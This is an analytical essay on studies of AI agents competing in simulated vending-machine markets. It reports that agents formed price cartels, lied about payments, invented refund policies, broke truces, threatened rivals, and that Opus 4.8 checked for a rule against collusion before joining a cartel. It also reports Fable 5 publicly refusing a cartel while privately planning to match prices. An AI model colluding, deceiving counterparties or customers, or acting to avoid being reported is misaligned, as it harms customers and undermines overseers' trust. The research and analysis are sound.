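Li and colleagues also repeated the whole analysis with two other models as judges. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash classified 11.5 percent of the emails as misaligned, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra classified 10.4 percent. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of Sonnet. But all three judges gave the same answers on the 50 hand-labelled emails, including the same three misaligned emails they missed, so comparing the judges with one another would not have revealed those errors.

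The order of the stages may also hide some collusion. If the program finds a materially false claim in an email, it moves the email into the false-claim category, regardless of Sonnet's first-stage label. An agent that proposed a price floor and lied about a payment in the same email would then count as a liar, not a colluder.

### Who sends such emails, and when

An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email if one of the last five emails from the same rival had been misaligned. The odds ratio was 1.65, which would raise a 10 percent chance to about 15.5 percent. When Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, the association remained, but the odds ratio fell to 1.42.

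For collusion, part of this pattern follows from the definition. Accepting a price proposal counts as a misaligned email, so every agreement reached in writing produces at least one misaligned reply. As Li and colleagues point out, the recipient could have refused or changed the subject, so the ratio partly measures how often agents accept, which is different from one agent's bad conduct corrupting another. And because most misaligned emails contain false claims, much of the effect might come from ordinary disputes, such as two agents arguing over an unpaid delivery.

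Agents with little stock had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending a misaligned email, mainly because of manipulation. For collusion and threats alone, the odds ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.31 to 2.35, so there's no sign that scarcity led agents to propose cartels.

The odds of an email being misaligned also fell over the year, by about 10 percent every 30 days, or roughly three-quarters in total. Li and colleagues had expected a rise, because people tend to cheat more as a known end approaches. They suggest that agents may probe their rivals early and then settle into a routine, or that the worst-behaved agents went bankrupt. Bankruptcy can't be the whole explanation, because the odds also fell within individual agents.

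The reported trend covers all misaligned emails together, so it is unclear whether collusion in particular declined. Fewer proposals wouldn't necessarily benefit customers, because agents that have agreed on a price of $2.50 have little reason to keep discussing it.

The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5 percent to 38.1 percent across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also served as the judge, had the highest share. Some of these rates are based on very few emails, since one model sent only 21. The misaligned emails from Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were mostly explicit collusion, while those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more mixed.

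The rate of misaligned emails varied far more between versions from the same company than between company averages. Models that earned more when playing alone were no more or less likely to send misaligned emails. This rate covers every kind of misalignment, so models that are better at business could still propose more cartels.

### Did the agents mean to do it?

The business scholar Eugene Soltes, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson and the doctoral student Harper Jung studied the same simulations in *Robber Bots* (2026), but they picked out revealing cases instead of counting them, as Li and colleagues did. They describe agents that refused refunds by calling defects normal variation, or invented company policies to avoid handling returns. Three agents formed a price cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate.

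A cartel of three sellers in a market of four is vulnerable because the fourth can charge slightly less and take its customers. This is presumably why Opus 4.6 wrote to George.

In the Harvard Gazette, Soltes argues that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it to maximise profit. The counts from Li and colleagues support this better for collusion than for lying. Of 218 misaligned emails with a reasoning summary, 33 had a summary that confirmed the intent, and most of those involved collusion. None of the summaries for the 131 false claims in that group confirmed an intent to deceive. The summaries leave out much of the models' reasoning, so more of the misconduct could have been intentional, but many of the false claims may be bookkeeping errors.

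The collusion was deliberate in the sense that it's hard to propose a price floor by accident, and the instructions neither asked for it nor prohibited it. Soltes goes further and compares some of the reasoning logs to *mens rea*, the criminal-law concept of a guilty mind. A plan to raise prices isn't enough to support that comparison, because an agent that lists price fixing among its routine tasks has a purpose but may never have considered whether it was doing anything wrong.

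Because agents paid for the text they generated, some also saved money by thinking less. They stopped considering refund requests individually and refused most of them, often without reading them properly. Soltes sees this as the kind of short-sightedness usually associated with people.

He suggests that the simplest solution is to hold the managers overseeing the software responsible for a cartel that an agent sets up. The drawback is that a company loses much of the benefit of an autonomous agent if a person has to check every decision.

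### Newer models

Since these games, Andon Labs has tested several newer models and reported how often they took part in price cartels. The figures for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 come from its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, and the rest come from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Setting | Runs with collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Other business simulations | 4 of 12 |
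| Claude Fable 5 | Other business simulations | 9 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Arena | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | Arena, against each other | 0 of 4 |

Collusion can be very common when measured by game. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first two rows count cartels that formed, while the Opus 5 figure counts any game in which it proposed or joined one.

The size of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also depends on whether we count emails or runs. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and the share of them about coordination was more than twice as large. It therefore sent at least 12 times as many coordination emails as Opus 4.8, but it had only a little over twice as many runs with a cartel.

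Behaviour has not steadily improved or worsened from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier models had. Opus 5 then took part in some way every time. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part.

The rivals also changed, which matters because a cartel requires at least two agents. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes games in which Opus 5 faced GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol itself suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. Opus 5.5 didn't collude, and neither did its two rivals. Testing Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 separately against the same rivals would show how much of the difference comes from the model itself.

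## Which vending-machine agreements are kept and which are broken

Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the vending-machine games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts are the closest thing to a record of how well language models keep agreements with competitors, but they don't include how many truces each model made.

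The table covers four rounds of Arena games from 2026, in which agents ran competing vending machines and could email each other.

| Round | Games | Proposed collusion | Accepted | Turned it down | Broke a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May: Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Unclear | Unclear | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, at times | Apparently an operator called Eastport |
| June: Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Only Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5, always | Unclear |
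| July: Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear | Unclear | Opus 5 (11 times), GPT-5.6 Sol (2), Kimi K3 (1) |
| September: Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | Nobody | Nobody | Opus 5.5, in its reasoning | Nobody |

### A deal that "held perfectly"

The most detailed account of an agreement comes from Opus 4.8. After a rival suggested coordinating prices, Opus 4.8 considered whether it might be reported. A tool existed for reporting other agents for unfair behaviour, but Opus 4.8 found no rule against coordinating prices by message, so it decided to go ahead and "keep it professional".

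Opus 4.8 then accepted by email and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. A few steps later, it wrote that it had confirmed the arrangement with both other parties and that "the collusion held perfectly."

That verdict came very early. An agent can take more than a dozen steps within a few simulated days, so the deal had hardly been tested. Opus 4.8 also called the arrangement tacit, but it was explicit collusion because the model had just agreed to it in writing.

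In another email, Opus 4.8 asked Eastport to restore its "benchmark prices" and promised to hold its own prices in the meantime. Eastport had evidently broken the agreement by cutting its prices, while Opus 4.8 kept to the agreed ones. Opus 4.8 warned that Eastport would run out of money first in a price war, because Opus 4.8 and an operator called Jordan had much larger reserves. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 often made such threats.

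The two emails may come from different games, so they can't be treated as the history of one agreement. The account of GPT-5.6 Sol's minimum price covers both the offer and the breach, but it doesn't include dates or prices. GPT-5.6 Sol may have undercut its own proposal because the offer was insincere, or because it meant the offer and then lost sales to another seller. Its reasoning at the time of the proposal could help show which explanation is right.

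An agent may also keep prices high for reasons unrelated to a deal. In the May games, Opus 4.8 priced Coke well above its competitors' prices and, citing "premium positioning", refused to lower the price even when the Coke stopped selling. An agent that prices this badly could comply with a price floor by accident. To count as evidence of compliance, a high price should at least come after the agreement, as the 34 percent rise did.

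Andon Labs found market allocation as well as price fixing in Opus 4.8's runs. The deals described above all concern prices, and it's unclear how the market divisions worked or how long they lasted.

### Refusals that may not last

Opus 4.8 turned down some offers. For example, it decided not to raise prices with George because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks Opus 4.8 refused such offers because it feared the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited ethics and integrity. A refusal based on fear depends on the agent believing that it would be punished for accepting. Opus 4.8 had the same worry about the deal that "held perfectly", but it joined after looking for a rule against it and finding none.

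Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement to Owen because both were losing money in "penny wars". It reasoned that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization" and that, at worst, Owen would ignore the proposal.

In the June games, Fable 5 started every attempt at collusion, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never accepted one. Opus 4.8 might still start a cartel itself, since Fable 5 may have written to everybody before Opus 4.8 could propose one. Andon Labs also cautions that five runs are very few. The larger comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in other simulations, 9 runs against 4, isn't conclusive either. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten.

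Fable 5 started the cartels but finished with less money than both of its rivals, including GPT-5.5, which had stayed out. GPT-5.5 may have profited by undercutting the prices that the others had agreed on. But Fable 5 also did worse than Opus 4.7 when running a machine alone, so it might have lost even without the cartels.

An agent can also refuse a deal and still do what the deal would have required. When Fable 5 was invited to join a cartel, it replied that it "can't and won't" agree to fix prices. According to NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, the model privately reasoned that matching its rivals' higher prices would probably earn everyone the most.

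Matching a competitor's price is legal and often sensible, and Li and colleagues' email study never counts it as misconduct. Li and colleagues would have classified Fable 5's reply as pro-competitive. But buyers pay the same high price whether Fable 5 joins the cartel or just matches its price. Checking whether Fable 5 did match it would require comparing Fable 5's prices before and after the refusal.

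Li and colleagues did find 69 other emails that their classifier had passed as harmless, but where the reasoning showed that the sender was knowingly misrepresenting something. These weren't necessarily about prices, but they show why a written refusal is weak evidence of what an agent will do next.

Opus 5 also noted at one point that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but TechRepublic reports that it later proposed colluding by setting price floors or splitting the products among the sellers. Unlike the firms in the two-product quantity game, which could not send messages, Opus 5 could offer in writing to divide the market.

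It is unknown whether the rivals accepted the split or, if they did, how long they kept to it. Product splits may last longer than price floors, because a seller who breaks a split has to do the extra work of stocking a rival's product. Comparing how long the two kinds of agreement last would test this.

The September games had no agreements to break. Opus 5.5's repeated rejections of collusion are stronger evidence than the four games alone. If half of all games with these models produced a cartel, four in a row without one would still happen about 6 percent of the time.

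These models declined to collude, but they were not reliable partners in general. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to pull, and that Opus 5.5 invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers.

### What 11 broken truces mean

Opus 5 broke 11 truces, but no published figure seems to show how many it made. Breaking 11 of 12 would make it a terrible partner, while breaking 11 of 60 would make it fairly dependable. It took part in collusion in every game, so it may have made more truces than its rivals and had more chances to break them.

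The length of each truce also matters. A truce that begins in February and breaks on the last day of December counts as one breach, as does a truce that breaks after an hour, but the first gives the sellers nearly all the benefit of a deal that never broke, while the second barely affects anyone.

Counting breaches can also mislead readers about who is harmed. Customers pay less when a seller breaks a price truce, so eleven truces that collapsed within a day would be better for them than one that lasted all year. A business whose agent breaks its word may well have reason to worry, and TechRepublic lists the broken truces among the model's risky behaviour.

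A more informative record would give the start of each truce, its terms, the first breach and the agent responsible. Researchers could then estimate the chance that a truce of a given age breaks on the next day. They could include truces still in force at the end of the year by counting them as having lasted at least until then. Identifying the first breach would separate the seller that broke the truce from rivals that cut their prices in retaliation. Otherwise, an agent that only ever retaliated could have as many recorded breaches as one that often broke truces first.

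The available profit figures also don't show whether breaking truces was profitable. A Vending Times article about the competitive games reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is also Opus 5's average on Andon Labs' single-player benchmark, where it had no rivals to make a truce with. The article appears to have mixed up the two sets of results.

### Why a 56.9 percent promise-keeping rate is about something else

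Li and colleagues checked only promises to send a rival money or products. Agents kept 56.9 percent of those made in misaligned emails, compared with 31.5 percent of those made in neutral ones.

The first number measures how often agents made the transfers they promised, not how often they honoured cartel agreements. A promised transfer is a single act, such as sending $40, while a price agreement requires a seller to pass up extra sales every day for as long as the deal lasts. An agent could easily be good at keeping one kind of promise and bad at keeping the other.

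Most of the misaligned emails weren't about collusion either. The 56.9 percent covers only promised transfers that were carried out. It would include an agent that falsely claimed to have paid for some cans and promised to send chips the next day, as long as it sent the chips. A seller that agreed to charge $2.50 and did so all year would be left out because it hadn't promised a transfer.

Even an email about a cartel could mislead readers about whether an agent kept its agreement. If an agent offered a rival $50 to join a price floor, paid the $50 and undercut the floor the next morning, the log would show that it kept its promise to pay, even though it broke the price agreement.

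The gap between 56.9 and 31.5 percent doesn't arise only because the models that misbehave most also keep more of their promises. Four models made at least five checkable promises in each kind of email, and all four kept a larger share of those in misaligned emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 83 percent of its promises in misaligned emails and 29 percent of those in other emails. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 39 and 24 percent.

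Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that misaligned emails are just talk from agents that can't follow through. Their reading seems right for transfers. The gap may arise because misaligned emails more often come from ongoing disputes, where a supplier of cans is waiting for its money, while neutral emails include vaguer offers that nobody accepts. If so, the gap reflects what agents promised more than how honest they were.

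Li and colleagues could use the same records to calculate a compliance rate for prices by comparing each specific price accepted by email with the prices at both machines on each of the following days.

### Customers who buy from the cheapest machine

Andon Labs reports that Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, which gives each seller a strong incentive to undercut an agreed price. Suppose three machines sell 30 cans a day between them, the cans cost the sellers $1 each, and the sellers have agreed to charge $2.50. Each sells 10 cans and makes a profit of $15 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.45, it sells all 30 and makes $43.50.

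The temptation to break a truce can't explain why some models broke more truces than others. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for the same customers in the same games, yet Opus 5 broke 11 truces and one of the others broke one. Opus 5 must have had more truces to break, been more willing to break them, or both.

The gain from cheating also depends on how quickly the other two sellers respond. If they cut prices to cost the next day, nobody earns anything until the truce resumes. The cheat gained $28.50 and now loses $15 a day, so two days of price war wipe out its gain. If the others take a week to respond, the cheat gains $199.50, and the price war would have to last 14 days to wipe that out. Each day of delay adds nearly two days to the price war needed.

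### Scoring and the wording of the prompt

That calculation assumes that each seller tries to maximize its own profit. In a contest for first place, a price war barely works as a punishment. The cheat's rivals sell nothing on the day it undercuts them, which puts it $43.50 ahead, and it keeps that lead even if everyone then earns nothing for a month.

Andon Labs used something like a contest in at least one round. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the system card (safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes an Arena prompt in which the agents competed with others at the same location under the threat that all but the most profitable would be shut down. But in the games that Li and colleagues studied, the agents were told to run the business profitably, and each was scored on its own profit.

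Li and colleagues also searched the stored prompts for language about deception or collusion and found none in the 52 of 58 they could read. That search was a good way to rule out a hint to form cartels, but it might have missed a threat of shutdown. It's unclear whether the later rounds with Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 used the threat, so a change in collusion between rounds could partly reflect a change in the prompt's wording.

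A contest can't fully explain this behavior, though. Agents that cared only about beating each other would see any offer of a truce as a trap, yet agents must have believed at least some of the offers. They probably cared about their own balance as well as their rank, or didn't think through what a contest implied.

The threat of shutdown in the prompt might matter most when several agents can survive. Two sellers could then gain by cooperating against a third, as Opus 4.8 threatened to do with Jordan against Eastport. Running the same models with and without the shutdown threat would show how much of the deal-breaking it causes.

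### Weak threats and missed price cuts

Opus 4.8's threat to Eastport was weaker than it sounds. The only unavoidable cost in the Arena is the $2 daily fee, so a seller with $500 in the bank could pay it for 250 days without selling anything. Unless Eastport was nearly out of money, a price war would have reduced its profits but not driven it out of business. Eastport could also have paused restocking until Opus 4.8 and Jordan stopped selling at cost.

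Opus 4.8 also delayed the punishment by writing to Eastport first. It kept its own prices up while it asked Eastport to comply, so Eastport could keep taking Opus 4.8's customers until the reply arrived. A warning is sensible if the price cut was a mistake, but it gives a deliberate cheat another day to undercut without being punished.

Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices by threatening to cut off supplies. A cutoff would hurt the buyer much more than the seller, so the threat could work even in a contest for first place. Andon Labs had seen earlier Claude models use supplies this way, but not Opus 4.8, which relied on price wars.

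Opus 5 had two rivals in each of six games, or 12 pairings in all, so each of the 11 truces it broke could have been in a different pairing. The count therefore doesn't establish that rivals kept forgiving Opus 5, which would be good evidence of weak punishment.

Sellers can't punish a price cut that they haven't noticed. Each agent can look up its rivals' prices and stock, but it has to remember to do so, and agents seem careless about checking facts in general. Li and colleagues found 755 emails containing a claim that the sender could have checked with one of its tools. The sender had checked at least one such claim immediately beforehand in only about a fifth of these emails. An agent that monitored a cartel this casually might miss a price cut for days. But a seller whose customers suddenly vanish has an obvious reason to look, and Opus 4.8 did notice what Eastport had done.

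Tran and Yu's method of forcing one agent to deviate in a copy of the game would help here. If Andon Labs made one machine cut its price for a day, the logs would show when each rival first checked the new price, when it responded, and how long it kept its own price down.

### Agents that forget what they agreed

An agent might also break a deal because the deal is no longer in its context. When a run outgrows the model's context window, the system compresses the history, which can remove details. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 had more than twice as many compressions as Opus 4.7. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and ended up with a dozen overlapping notes. A price floor from March could easily have been missing from those notes by June.

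Agents in the email study were often wrong about their own recent dealings. They made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their bank records. In 73 percent of these cases, the agent had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. An agent that misstates a payment after reading its bank records could also forget a truce or misremember the agreed price.

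Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. A similar rule for truces would help separate forgotten agreements from deliberate breaches. It would count a breach as deliberate only if the agreement was still in the agent's context or the agent mentioned the deal in its reasoning.

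The experimenters could test how much forgetting matters by keeping a list of each agent's current agreements at the top of its context, where compression can't remove it. If truces then last much longer, many of the earlier breaches were probably mistakes.
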